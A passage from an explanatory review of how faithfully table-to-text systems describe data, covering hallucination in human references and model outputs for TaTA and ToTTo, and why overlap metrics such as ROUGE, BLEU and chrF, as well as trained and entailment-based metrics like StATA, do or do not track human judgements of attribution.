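| References | 83.9% | 91.0% | 76% |
| T5-Small | 86.5% | 88.6% | 77% |
| T5-Base | 91.1% | 86.6% | 79% |
| T5-XL | 89.4% | 85.1% | 76% |
| ByT5-Base | 78.9% | 88.5% | 70% |
| ByT5-XL | 79.5% | 86.2% | 69% |

The human-written references had the highest share of attributable sentences, but only T5-XL scored significantly lower. On both tests together, the three T5 models did about as well as the references. Annotators judged the references on different tables from the models' outputs, so differences of a few points are not meaningful.

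Part of the contrast with TaTA comes from the stricter first AIS test, which raises the attributable share by removing vague sentences before the second test. But a stricter test cannot explain why 76% of ToTTo's references passed both tests, against 53% of TaTA's. Much of that gap probably comes from the deletion of unsupported phrases from ToTTo's references.

Model size also mattered far less in ToTTo than in TaTA. T5-Small did as well as T5-XL on ToTTo, while small models failed almost completely on TaTA. ToTTo is easier for a small model because the text is all in English, there are only a few highlighted cells to describe, and there are about 17 times as many training examples.

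Human-written references were even less faithful when their writers had not been asked to keep to a source. In the same study, annotators judged only 54% of the interpretable news-summary references and 16% of the dialogue references to be attributable. This is probably because journalists assumed their readers knew the background, and crowdworkers added their own experiences to make conversations more engaging.

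### What models learn from such references

A model trained on references learns to write sentences like them, including details that no one could get from the table. If survey writers often name a country or give a reason, the model learns to do the same, and has to invent the country or reason when the table doesn't provide one.

*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, the 2026 study with 30 checked outputs per model, mainly examines LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in a sequence of blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. For one ToTTo item, the models received a year (2016), a film title (*Kids in Love*) and a role (Evelyn). In the reference, Alma Jodorowsky played Evelyn, but her name is not in the input and presumably came from the title of the Wikipedia page. LLaDA generated the name Maisie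 Williams, and a version with extra training on ToTTo generated Colin Hanks.

Both answers are hallucinations. But the reference is not fully supported by that input either, because it includes a name that a model could only recall or guess. After training on 5,000 pairs of tables and references, LLaDA produced a smaller share of faithful outputs, and the share with a wrong person, place or other entity rose from 23% to 40%. References that name people missing from the input could explain this, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

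The study is too small to settle much. With 30 outputs, a measured rate of 47% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 64%. The error categories are also hard to interpret. For LLaDA they add up to 120%, which is possible if some outputs contained two kinds of error, but for GPT-Neo they add up to only 64%, which leaves about a third of its outputs unexplained. GPT-Neo and GPT-2 produced no faithful sentences, but they are much smaller than LLaDA, with 1.3 billion and 117 million parameters respectively, so their failure is weak evidence about whether writing in passes is better than writing from left to right.

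Filtering the training data is hard to do well. Some of TaTA's training charts had no printed values, so any figures in their descriptions are unsupported. Gehrmann and colleagues tried leaving out those tables, and then tried removing references that had no overlap with the table's contents. Neither step clearly improved the results, according to a metric they had trained on the human judgements. An overlap filter would keep a reference with three correct figures and one outside fact, because most of its content matches the table.

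### Treating references as correct answers

In TaTA, a single reference is only slightly more likely to pass than to fail, though references are often treated as the right answer. Having several helps. If each reference had an independent 53% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass for 90% of tables, but all three would pass for only 15%. The true figures are probably closer together, because sentences from the same paragraph tend to share faults. The next section explains how these faults affect metrics that compare outputs with references.

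Systems should be able to do better than the 53% scored by the human-written references, which are only a sample of what survey writers happened to publish. A careful person asked to write one supported sentence about a small table should pass nearly every time, and Gehrmann and colleagues set the target for systems close to 100%. A system that "matches human performance" on TaTA could still fail on almost half of its sentences.

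### Human evaluations of newer models

Most current systems don't need references for training, because a general-purpose model can describe a table from an instruction alone. One human comparison, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), suggests that this helps. A prompted language model produced fewer major hallucinations, meaning facts that the data did not support, than a set of rules generated with a language model's help. BART, an older neural model fine-tuned for the task, produced the most. The rules produced the fewest minor hallucinations, such as misspelt names.

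The closest recent evaluation to TaTA's subject is by Song and colleagues, who included captions for data from Our World in Data, a site that publishes statistics on health and other subjects. Each input gives one indicator for one country over time, such as the share of people in Thailand vaccinated against COVID-19. Three researchers marked errors in descriptions of 12 such series by four systems:

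| System | Errors per description |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters, instruction only | 1.92 |
| The same, trained on human-written descriptions of other kinds of data | 1.94 |
| The same, trained on a larger model's descriptions of similar data | 0.72 |
| The larger model, 32 billion parameters | 1.25 |

Training on about 40,000 human-written texts did not improve the small model's performance on this task, probably because the texts described short lists of facts instead of long series of numbers. Training on machine-written descriptions of such series cut its errors by more than half. The small model then made fewer errors than its larger teacher model, though with only 12 series that could be luck. On weather forecasts, the larger model was clearly better, with 0.78 errors per text against the small model's 1.67.

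These rates are not estimates of everyday performance, since Song and colleagues chose the inputs to represent different types of error, and the annotators were members of the research team. The inputs were also much longer than TaTA's tables. However, *FreshTab*'s crowdworkers, who checked the output of four open models on 50 tables from each benchmark, found errors often enough to suggest that shorter Wikipedia tables are not easy either.

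A much larger evaluation used simpler data. In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) report human ratings of 8,280 English texts and 3,240 Spanish ones, mostly from systems that used language models. Each input had two to seven facts. Some inputs contained deliberately false facts, such as a birth year of 1961 for Lady Gaga, and others described invented people, so systems could not rely on facts from their training data. At least two people rated each text from 1 to 7 on four questions, including whether it contained only information from the table.

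On that question, the English averages for data from an unfamiliar source ranged from 4.12 to 5.81. An average of 5.81 does not necessarily mean that a system often invented facts, as the scores of RDFpyrealb suggest. This system uses only rules and has little scope for inventing facts, yet it averaged 5.47 on the more familiar data, where the best system scored 5.62. Its grammar scores were the lowest of any system's, and raters may have marked it down on accuracy because it read badly. The ratings are useful for ranking systems, but they can't be converted into a share of texts with errors.

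None of these studies measures how often the strongest commercial models of 2026 misdescribe a survey table. These models probably make errors less often than small open models do, but how much less often is unknown.

### African languages

There is even less evidence for the languages TaTA was built to serve. Sedoc and colleagues also collected 2,700 Swahili texts, but people were still rating them when the English and Spanish results came out.

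Haussmann (2025), in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation*, returned to TaTA and trained mT5 models to write questions and answers about a table before describing it. Haussmann considered human judgement the best test but did not have the time or money for it, so relied on automatic metrics.

Haussmann still found several kinds of error in the outputs. One model wrote that a figure had "increased from 15 percent to 15 percent", which copies a common phrase from survey reports without its meaning. Other sentences stopped halfway or repeated the same words, especially in languages other than English. When the questions were in English and the description was meant to be in another language, the models sometimes mixed the two. One English sentence contained the Swahili for "29 percent of women" and placed Tanzanian women in the United States. These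 were small and medium-sized mT5 models, so the examples may not be typical of current systems.

The 2022 judgements therefore appear to be the main human evidence on table descriptions in Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yorùbá. Updating them would not be a huge task. One person per language could judge a new model's output for all 763 test tables in about 40 hours in total, assuming the pace ToTTo's annotators eventually reached, a little over three minutes per sentence. Using three annotators per sentence would take about 120 hours and would also show how much annotators agree in each language, which the original study could not. Newly published tables would be better, because current models may have seen TaTA's during training.

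## Why similarity to a reference does not measure faithfulness

A reference-based metric measures how closely an output resembles what a survey writer published. About half of TaTA's references fail the annotators' tests. Even with perfect references, such a metric could score a false sentence above a true one, because the false sentence may differ from the reference by a single number while the true one shares almost no words with it.

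### Counting shared words and characters

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a family of metrics that score summaries by the words they share with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Recall divides the number of matches by the number of words or pairs in the reference, while precision divides it by the number in the output. Lin's original formula used recall, but researchers now also report precision and F1. BLEU, an older metric for machine translation, is similar but based on precision.

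One of TaTA's references for the ownership table, shortened, is "Only 18% of women own a house". The output "Only 40% of women own a house" is false, but six of its seven words match the reference, so its ROUGE-1 precision, recall and F1 are all about 0.86. The output "Fewer than one woman in five owns a home" is true, but it shares only the word "a" with the reference, so its precision is 1/9, its recall is 1/7 and its F1 is 0.125.

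ROUGE-L takes word order into account by finding the longest series of words that occurs in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-2 gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score, while ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5. The improvement is small. If the reference is "Men are more than twice as likely as women to own a home", swapping "men" and "women" makes the sentence false, but it still scores 0.85 on ROUGE-L and a perfect 1 on ROUGE-1.

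chrF compares sequences of characters instead of words. Gehrmann and colleagues used sequences of one to six characters and gave recall twice the importance of precision. The metric gives some credit for "owns" when the reference has "own", which is useful in languages whose words take many forms. But it has no way of knowing that two wrong digits matter more than two wrong letters.

### BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity

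In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) tried to get beyond matching words by training a model based on BERT to predict how people would rate an output, given a reference. Human ratings are scarce, so they first trained it on about 6.5 million altered versions of Wikipedia sentences, each paired with its original. They made the altered versions by blanking out words and having BERT fill the gaps, by translating sentences into another language and back, and by deleting words. For each pair, the model learned to predict several signals, including the BLEU and ROUGE scores and whether one sentence follows from the other. They then trained it on human ratings, mostly of translations.

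BLEURT can treat "house" and "home" as near-synonyms, and its training on contradictions might help it detect a changed number. But it does not take the table as input. Even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would give a low score to a true observation that is missing from the references, such as the statement in the booklet that six in ten men do not own a house.

This is a bigger problem for table descriptions than for translation. A translator has to express the original sentence's meaning, so good translations tend to resemble one another. Haussmann points out that a table, especially a large one, allows vastly more correct sentences than a sentence allows correct translations. Adding references helps only if one of them contains the same observation as the output.

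### Looking for the words in the table

Gehrmann and colleagues also tested a simple reference-free metric, Table F1. If *R* is the set of different words in the table's cells and headers, and *C* is the set of different words in the output, then:

- precision = |*R* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|
- recall = |*R* ∩ *C*| / |*R*|

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With its row headers written out in full ("Own a home alone or jointly"), the ownership table has 13 different words and numbers. The false output contains four of them ("40", "women", "own" and "a"), so its precision is 4/7, its recall is 4/13 and its F1 is 0.40. The reference has the same score, because 18 and 40 are both in the table. An invented number such as 16 would lower the score to 0.30, but Table F1 can't detect a number from the table attached to the wrong group.

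PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) combines the two approaches. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues presented it in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019). They designed it for WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies and their fact tables, because 62% of the references they checked contained information missing from the table.

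In one reference, Michael Dahlquist is described as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but Silkworm isn't in his table. A false sentence that puts him in the Grateful Dead scores 0.79 on BLEU, while a correct one that calls him a drummer from Seattle scores only 0.73. The order is reversed on PARENT, where the false sentence scores 0.76 and the correct one scores 0.84.

To calculate precision, PARENT gives each word sequence in the output full credit if it appears in the reference. Otherwise the credit is *w*, the share of the sequence's words that appear in the table. The precision for sequences of a given length is the average credit, and PARENT combines lengths one to four with a geometric mean. Recall has two parts. The first is the share of the reference that the output reproduces, with each sequence weighted by *w* so that a system loses little for omitting "Silkworm". The second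 is the share of the table's content that the output mentions.

PARENT can therefore credit correct information that the reference lacks, but it also credits the 40 in the false output because that number is in the table. The false sentence has a single-word precision of 1. Longer sequences such as "only 40" get partial credit, which lowers the overall precision to 0.86.

| Metric | "Only 40% of women own a house" (false) | "Fewer than one woman in five owns a home" (true) |
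|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| chrF | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Table F1 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| PARENT, precision only | 0.86 | 0.17 |

These calculations use whole words, except for chrF, and treat "40%" as "40" when looking it up in the table. Gehrmann and colleagues split text into the smaller pieces that mT5 uses, so their program would give somewhat different numbers. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that their simple word matching doesn't handle paraphrases, and they leave complex inferences from the table to future work. In TaTA, most attributable sentences require such inferences.

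### Testing a metric against human verdicts

One example can show how a metric fails but not how often. To find out, researchers calculate the metric's score for many sentences that people have judged and measure how well the two agree. The usual statistic is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. When the human verdict is yes or no, the formula becomes

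*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *s* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the metric's average scores for sentences that passed and failed, *s* is the standard deviation of all its scores, and *p* is the share of sentences that passed. The last term makes the result depend on the base rate, meaning how many of the sentences are good.

AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones, avoids this problem. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

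Suppose an automatic check gives the right answer for 80% of good sentences and 80% of bad ones, and we apply it to two sets of 1,000 sentences.

| | Half are good | A tenth are good |
|---|---|---|
| Good sentences accepted | 400 of 500 | 80 of 100 |
| Bad sentences accepted | 100 of 500 | 180 of 900 |
| Share of accepted sentences that are good | 80% | 31% |
| Correlation | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

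The check is equally accurate in both sets, but its correlation is much lower in the second. Correlations from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers also report how many sentences passed. The AUC is easier to compare, but it does not show that most of the accepted sentences in the second set are bad.

These are sentence-level figures. For a system-level correlation, researchers average each system's metric scores and human scores, then correlate the averages. Averaging reduces the effect of random errors, as it does with annotators' mistakes, so a metric that is nearly useless for checking one sentence can still rank systems well. However, averaging doesn't remove errors that consistently favour one kind of system, and a correlation based on only a few systems can be high by chance.

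### How the metrics did on TaTA

Gehrmann and colleagues compared the metrics with their annotators' judgments of whether each sentence was both understandable and attributable. Where a table had several references, they used the one that gave the highest score.

| Metric | Sentence-level correlation with U+A |
|---|---|
| chrF | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.13 |
| BLEURT | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 0.11 |
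| Table F1 | 0.05 |

The low base rate explains only a small part of the weak correlation. On average, about 17% of the three systems' outputs passed both tests. At that rate, a check that was right 80% of the time on good and bad sentences alike would have a correlation of 0.49. A correlation of 0.16 corresponds to a check that is right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A metric that Gehrmann and colleagues trained on human ratings of TaTA sentences reached 0.66, equivalent to an AUC of 0.91, so the human verdicts were consistent enough to predict.

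The metrics predicted understandability alone poorly, even though it should be easier to predict because it depends much less on the table. BLEURT had the highest correlation, at 0.22, and none of the others exceeded 0.13. Haussmann later tested BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their meaning in context, against TaTA's verdicts on attribution. The correlation was 0.12, so more flexible matching did not help much with attribution either.

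The evidence on PARENT is mixed. Dhingra and colleagues compared metrics with people's preferences between pairs of texts on WikiBio. Across four very different systems, PARENT's system-level correlation with those preferences was 0.91, against 0.52 for ROUGE and 0.55 for BLEU. Across 13 versions of one model, the correlation was 0.76 for PARENT and −0.59 for ROUGE, so a developer who chose the version with the best ROUGE score would probably have picked one that people liked less. But on individual pairs, even PARENT gave the higher score to the text people preferred only about 60% of the time.

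Gehrmann and colleagues could not calculate a sentence-level correlation for PARENT because it gave them only one score for the whole test set, but they report that it did similarly poorly at the system level. The difference from WikiBio makes sense because a biography mostly repeats names, dates and occupations from its table, so finding the right words is good evidence that the text is correct. A survey description is more likely to compare figures, and the same words can make a true or a false comparison.

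Dhingra and colleagues also found that faithful references do not necessarily make BLEU reliable. Across the 13 similar versions, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was worst when the researchers used only references that the table fully supported. Those references tended to omit much of the table, so BLEU penalised outputs that correctly included more of it, while people did not.

### Choosing the wrong language

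Poor metrics can lead researchers to the wrong conclusions. Gehrmann and colleagues trained a separate model on each of TaTA's eight training languages and tested every model on all eight. They wanted to know which language's training data was most useful for describing tables in the others. This matters to anyone who can afford to collect data in only one language.

On the average of the standard metrics, Hausa and Yorùbá appeared to be the strongest languages, but models trained on Swahili did best in almost every case on the metric trained on human ratings. The standard metrics also did not show how weak the smaller models were. A team that relied on them might have collected more Hausa or Yorùbá data when Swahili would have helped more.

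The conclusion about Swahili also comes from a metric. The annotators judged outputs only from models trained on all the languages together, so no one has checked the single-language models by hand. Still, the trained metric's scores matched the annotators' judgments far better on the sentences they did judge, which makes its result more credible.

Similarity scores are also hard to compare between languages. In the training data, the average Table F1 of the human-written references is 0.31 in Yorùbá and 0.16 in English, although the tables are the same and most of the Yorùbá sentences are translations. The most likely reason is that mT5 breaks a Yorùbá sentence into about 280 pieces, compared with 134 for an English one, and shorter pieces are more likely to match by accident.

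Haussmann's results show a smaller conflict between metrics. Having a model write questions and answers before describing an English table lowered its chrF from 0.33 to 0.30 and its BLEU from 0.15 to 0.11. Its score on a retrained version of the TaTA metric rose slightly, from 0.513 to 0.523. That gain is too small to prove that the method works, but a developer who looked only at chrF and BLEU would have rejected it. Part of the drop in those two scores may be due to different wording in the descriptions.

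### When similarity is good enough

The main argument for these metrics is that they save time. Lin estimated that even simple manual scoring for a large summarisation evaluation would take over 3,000 hours, whereas a program can compare thousands of outputs with references in minutes. Another advantage is that the results are repeatable, while human evaluation scores can change a lot when a second team repeats the evaluation. But repeating the results requires the same software and settings, and Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, found that about 64% of papers using BLEU gave no implementation details.

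Defenders can also argue that developers need a metric to rank systems, not to judge single sentences. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) provides the best evidence on this. It collects 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter borrowed thresholds from medicine, where researchers test whether an easily measured quantity, such as the amount of virus in a patient's blood, predicts the patient's outcome. A correlation of at least 0.85 counts as high, and one from 0.70 to 0.85 counts as medium.

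For machine translation, most system-level correlations were medium or high, but correlations for individual translations were poor. Correlations were poor at both levels for natural language generation, the field that includes table descriptions. Reiter concludes that developers of translation systems can use BLEU to reject bad ideas, but that researchers should not use it to evaluate individual texts or other kinds of systems, or as their main evidence that a method works.

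Even in translation, BLEU's correlation with human rankings varied widely. Over ten years of one annual competition, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 for German-to-English systems and from −0.43 to 0.83 for English-to-German systems. A good result in one test is therefore weak evidence that BLEU will work in the next. The human evaluations were also limited, because only one of the 34 papers compared system-level BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the texts. All of those correlations were low or negative.

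Reiter's review leaves open the possibility that BLEU works for some tasks outside translation. Dhingra and colleagues tested metrics on nine systems from the WebNLG challenge, which had to put one to five facts into words. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.86 for grammar and 0.78 for whether the text matched the facts. PARENT's correlation for matching the facts was 0.88. People had written the WebNLG references to express those facts, and a system had to include all of them. The systems had little choice of what to say, so a good output was likely to resemble a reference. In TaTA, by contrast, systems choose their own subject, and many references contain outside information.

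On TaTA, chrF ranks the three systems in the same order as the annotators do, in at least one of the training set-ups that used all the languages. mT5-XXL scored 0.40, the small model with extra African-language text 0.35 and the ordinary small model 0.33. But the annotators passed 44%, 4% and 3% of their sentences, so a more than tenfold difference in pass rate corresponds to a chrF gap of only 0.05 to 0.07. A developer could use chrF to notice that a training run had gone badly wrong, but a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two decent systems would mean very little.

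This problem grows as systems improve. Sellam and colleagues selected increasingly good translations from a human-rated set and found that BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT all agreed less with people as quality rose. Telling a good translation from a bad one is easier than ranking several good ones. Current language models rarely write the gibberish that the small mT5 models produced, so a metric for comparing them has to detect wrong figures and comparisons, which word matching is worst at detecting.

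Researchers still use these metrics widely. Schmidtová and colleagues examined 110 papers from 2023 and found that metrics based on word overlap made up 62% of metric uses in data-to-text generation. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that BLEU and ROUGE remained in use, usually alongside newer metrics. Researchers can reasonably report an old metric so that readers can compare a system with earlier ones. But in the 2023 papers, they gave no reason for 77% of the metrics they used, and justified only five of more than 600 uses by pointing to agreement with human judgements.

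## Metrics that check the sentence against the table

A metric that compares the sentence with the table doesn't depend on good references. Table F1 does this, but it doesn't check which number belongs to which group. Researchers have built better checks in four ways. They extract facts from the sentence and look them up in the table, use a model to judge whether the sentence follows from the table, train a model on annotators' judgments, or turn the sentence into a program and run it on the table.

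### Looking up extracted facts

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, started from the idea that extracting facts from a text is easier than writing an accurate one. They worked with reports of basketball games, which come with tables of statistics. Each statistic became a record with an entity, a value and a type, such as "Miami Heat", "95" and "points". Their metric has three steps:

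1. Find every pair of an entity and a value in a sentence.
2. Use a neural classifier to predict which of 39 types of record the pair expresses, or whether the two are unrelated.
3. Look for the completed record in the tables.

The score is the share of extracted records that appear in the tables. The researchers automatically matched human-written reports with the statistics, so nobody had to label training examples by hand. If a player had five rebounds and five assists, the classifier could choose either type for "five".

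On the ownership table, a metric like this should catch "Only 40% of women own a house", because no record combines women, home ownership and 40. But the classifier needs a fixed list of record types. Every basketball game has the same kinds of statistics, while TaTA's tables cover topics from malaria testing to land, each with its own headers.

For basketball, the metric showed differences that BLEU did not. By the metric, 99% of the facts from a simple program that put numbers into set sentences were in the tables, compared with 71% for the best neural model, although the program's BLEU score was less than half as high (6.9 against 14.5). Human raters also counted supported and contradicted facts in sentences from 20 games. By their counts, the tables supported 42%, 56%, 68% and 67% of the facts from four neural models, while the metric gave 48%, 58%, 61% and 69%. The first model scored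 lowest on both measures, but the metric put the fourth eight points above the third, whereas the raters' figures for those two differed by only one point.

The metric's main weakness is that it ignores any claim it can't extract. The classifier recovered only about 60% of the facts it should have found. Thomson and Reiter report that the metric can detect only wrong names and numbers, and finds fewer than 40% of those. One neural report included the claim that the Rockets had out-rebounded the Rockets, a comparison that can't be checked against any single record. Many claims in TaTA would be of this kind, because over 75% of its attributable sentences require reasoning over several cells.

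Eurecom, a French research school, entered a later lookup system in Thomson and Reiter's shared task. The system identified each claim, worked out who and what the claim was about, and queried the game data. It found only 8% of the mistakes, and only 31% of the passages it flagged were actually wrong.

### Asking whether the sentence follows from the table

An entailment model predicts whether a statement follows from given evidence. *TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains about 118,000 statements on 16,000 Wikipedia tables for training and testing such models. Crowdworkers wrote true statements and then rewrote them to be false, keeping the length and style. They were not allowed to simply add "not". A model given only the statements, without the tables, was therefore right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

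The researchers tried two approaches. The first turned the table into rough sentences ("row one's game is 51; the date is February") and had BERT classify the table and statement together. Without the connecting words, the model learned nothing useful. The second approach searched for a small program that expressed the statement, using about 50 functions such as counting, averaging and finding a maximum. A word like "more" suggested a function that compares two numbers. A classifier then picked the most plausible program, whose result became the verdict.

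Both approaches were right about 65% of the time. On a smaller test set, they reached 68 to 69% and people scored 92%. These model scores are from 2019 and later models have done much better, but the program search is still a useful example of how verdicts can be right for the wrong reasons. The correct program was among the candidates for only about 30% of statements. A system that always chose it when possible and otherwise guessed would be right 65% of the time (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5), so many of the right verdicts must have come from wrong programs.

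Two later models suit tables better. TAPAS receives the row and column of each word along with the text, and TAPEX is trained on database queries before it is trained to judge statements. But their judgements correlated with those of *FreshTab*'s annotators at only 0.12 and 0.11.

TabFact's contents may be part of the reason. Each table either supports or contradicts every statement paired with it. Chen and colleagues left out statements that were neither supported nor contradicted, because workers confused them with false ones. They also excluded vague words such as "few" and "might", and anything that required outside knowledge. TabFact therefore doesn't train a model to handle a sentence like "Women own less land because tradition stands in their way", which the table neither supports nor contradicts.

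Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, turned each fact into a sentence with a template, then checked entailment in both directions using a RoBERTa model trained to recognize entailment in ordinary text. If the facts together don't entail the generated text, the text contains a hallucination. If the text doesn't entail one of the facts, it has left that fact out.

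For example, the facts might be that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is by the river. The sentence "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area" fails both checks because it adds that children are welcome and omits that Blue Spice is a pub. Only the hallucination check would apply to TaTA, since a sentence about a table doesn't have to report everything in it.

This method needs no references and no training on the task. On restaurant descriptions, it agreed with a hand-written checking script 93% of the time. On WebNLG, its confidence scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with human ratings, compared with 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR, another reference-based metric. When Dušek and Kasner reread 100 disagreements from each dataset, they sided with their metric in 42 cases for WebNLG and 45 for restaurants, so its true accuracy was probably higher than measured.

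The method's typical mistake is to reject a reasonable paraphrase, such as "cheap" for a price range of "less than £20". It agreed with expert judgements on about 98% of one system's outputs but only 70% of human-written descriptions, which are more varied. However, the published precision and recall imply that only about 9% of the system's outputs contained errors, so accepting every output would have scored about 91%.

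Survey descriptions add another difficulty, because the model has to calculate. From "18% of women own a home" and "40% of men own a home", it would have to work out that men are more than twice as likely to own one. The best automatic entry in Thomson and Reiter's shared task, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, partly solved this problem. It first used rules to write out facts that could be derived from the game data, then selected the facts closest in meaning to the sentence and used a language model to look for errors. Thomson and Reiter report that it found 78% of the wrong numbers and 75% of the wrong names, but only 51% of the wrong words.

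### StATA, a metric trained on the annotators' verdicts

Gehrmann and colleagues built a metric called StATA (Statistical Assessment of Table-to-Text in African languages) by fine-tuning mT5-XXL, the model that had written the best descriptions, on their annotators' verdicts for the development set. Its 752 tables, with up to four judged sentences each, provided about 3,000 examples. They labeled a sentence 1 if it was both understandable and attributable, and 0 otherwise.

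The model takes the linearised table and the sentence as input and outputs a number for one special token. Training reduces the difference between that number and the target of 0 or 1. To score a new sentence, the program forces the model to produce the token and uses the token's probability as the score. Training ran for 2,500 steps of 32 examples each and used each sentence about 27 times.

Gehrmann and colleagues trained three variants and compared their scores with the annotators' verdicts. They also trained the table-only variant starting from mT5-base, which has 580 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

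| What the model reads with the sentence | Starting model | Correlation with U+A |
|---|---|---|
| Table | mT5-XXL | 0.66 |
| Table and three references | mT5-XXL | 0.61 |
| Three references | mT5-XXL | 0.53 |
| Table | mT5-base | 0.21 |

The best of these figures is equivalent to an AUC of 0.91 and is far above chrF's 0.16. Adding references made the result slightly worse, perhaps because so many of them contain information from outside the table. The verdicts alone are not enough, since mT5-base, a small starting model trained on the same examples, was barely better than chrF.

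The reference-only variant has a serious fault that correlation does not reveal. Its scores for the two small models averaged about 0.5, although annotators had rejected 96 to 97% of their sentences. It scored mT5-XXL higher, at about 0.76, but an average of 0.5 clearly does not mean that half the sentences are acceptable. The table-only variant's averages for the small models were between 0.00 and 0.11, much closer to the human verdicts. For mT5-XXL trained on all the languages, its averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.61, while annotators passed 44% of that model's sentences, so even the best variant's score is not an estimate of the pass rate.

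### What a correlation of 0.66 can hide

The wide gap in pass rates between mT5-XXL and the small models makes a high correlation easier to achieve. A metric that checked no numbers and simply gave 1 to every sentence from mT5-XXL and 0 to every other sentence would have a correlation of 0.51 with the verdicts and an AUC of 0.82.

StATA's table-only variant does better than this, so it has probably learned something about which sentences a table supports. The reference-only variant, at 0.53, is barely better. A developer choosing between two good models needs to know how well StATA separates right from wrong sentences by the same model, but Gehrmann and colleagues report only the correlation for all systems together.

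Annotators passed 66% of mT5-XXL's Swahili sentences and 28% of its Hausa ones, and some of that gap may come from how strictly each team applied the rules. Whatever the cause, a metric trained on these verdicts can improve its correlation with them by giving Swahili sentences higher scores.

A good practical reason to use StATA anyway is that human evaluation is slow. Gehrmann and colleagues' comparison of training languages produced about 6,100 sentences for a single model size. Judging each sentence once would take about 330 hours at the pace ToTTo's annotators eventually reached.

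Gehrmann and colleagues also say StATA's correlation is on par with the agreement between the annotators and the researchers' own ratings. Agreement as close as a person's would make it easier to defend replacing people with StATA, but they seem to be comparing StATA's AUC of 0.91 with the annotators' F1 of 0.90 and 0.91. AUC and F1 measure different things, so the similar numbers don't show that StATA is as reliable as an annotator.

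The larger problem is that StATA was tested on data much like its training data. The test tables were new, but they came from the same kind of health report, the sentences came from the same three systems, and the annotators followed the same instructions. A high correlation here doesn't show that StATA would work on sentences from a current language model, which would write far less gibberish.

Gehrmann and colleagues didn't test StATA on an unseen language either. They had Russian tables, but didn't use the metric on them because it had no Russian training data.

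Some trained metrics, including BLEURT, have transferred poorly to table descriptions. Haussmann tested FactKB, a metric for whether a summary is faithful to an article, and found a correlation of 0.22 with TaTA's verdicts. These results make it risky to assume that StATA would work with a newer model, but they don't prove that it would fail, because moving from articles to tables is a bigger change than moving from mT5 to a newer model.

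Checking this risk would take fairly little work. Annotators could judge perhaps 200 sentences from the new system in each language, and researchers could calculate StATA's AUC on those sentences alone. If the AUC were close to 0.5, the metric would be useless for that system, however well it had performed in 2022.

### Haussmann's smaller version and its use on question-answer plans

Haussmann trained the table-only variant again with mT5-Large (1.2 billion parameters) and reached a correlation of 0.59. This is a surprisingly large improvement on the 0.21 that Gehrmann and colleagues found with mT5-base, which is about half the size.

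The way Haussmann divided the data may explain part of the difference. Gehrmann and colleagues kept the training and test tables separate. Haussmann combined the two sets of verdicts and divided the 6,124 sentences at random, apparently without keeping sentences about the same table together. Each table exists in eight languages, with up to four judged sentences per language, so nearly every test sentence would have had around 25 others about the same table in the training data. Haussmann also had more training examples, 4,900 instead of about 3,000.

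The scores from this version need careful interpretation because they cover a narrow range. Haussmann (2024) gives two examples in *Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation with Question-Answer Plans*, the dissertation behind the paper. A correct sentence about the 75% of married women who take part in decisions about their health care scored 0.727, and a garbled one with an invented figure scored 0.490.

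This is probably because the program applies the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to a raw number that the model was already trained to push towards 0 or 1. The function turns 0 into 0.50 and 1 into 0.73, so a score of 0.5 means something close to "reject", not "undecided".

Haussmann used the metric to test whether models describe tables more faithfully if they first write a "blueprint" of questions and answers. To create blueprints for training, software split each English reference into claims and generated five question-answer pairs for each claim. It dropped any pair with a number that was not in the table and kept the one closest in wording to the reference. For example, one question asked for the average number of children that young Nigerian women with low empowerment would like, and the answer was "6.8".

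On English tables, mT5-small's StATA score rose from 0.513 to 0.523, and its FactKB score rose from 0.24 to 0.28. The StATA gain of 0.01 is only about 4% of the range between 0.50 and 0.73. Haussmann considers it significant because the range is narrow, and remarks that a rise of 0.1 is large, but that is ten times the actual gain.

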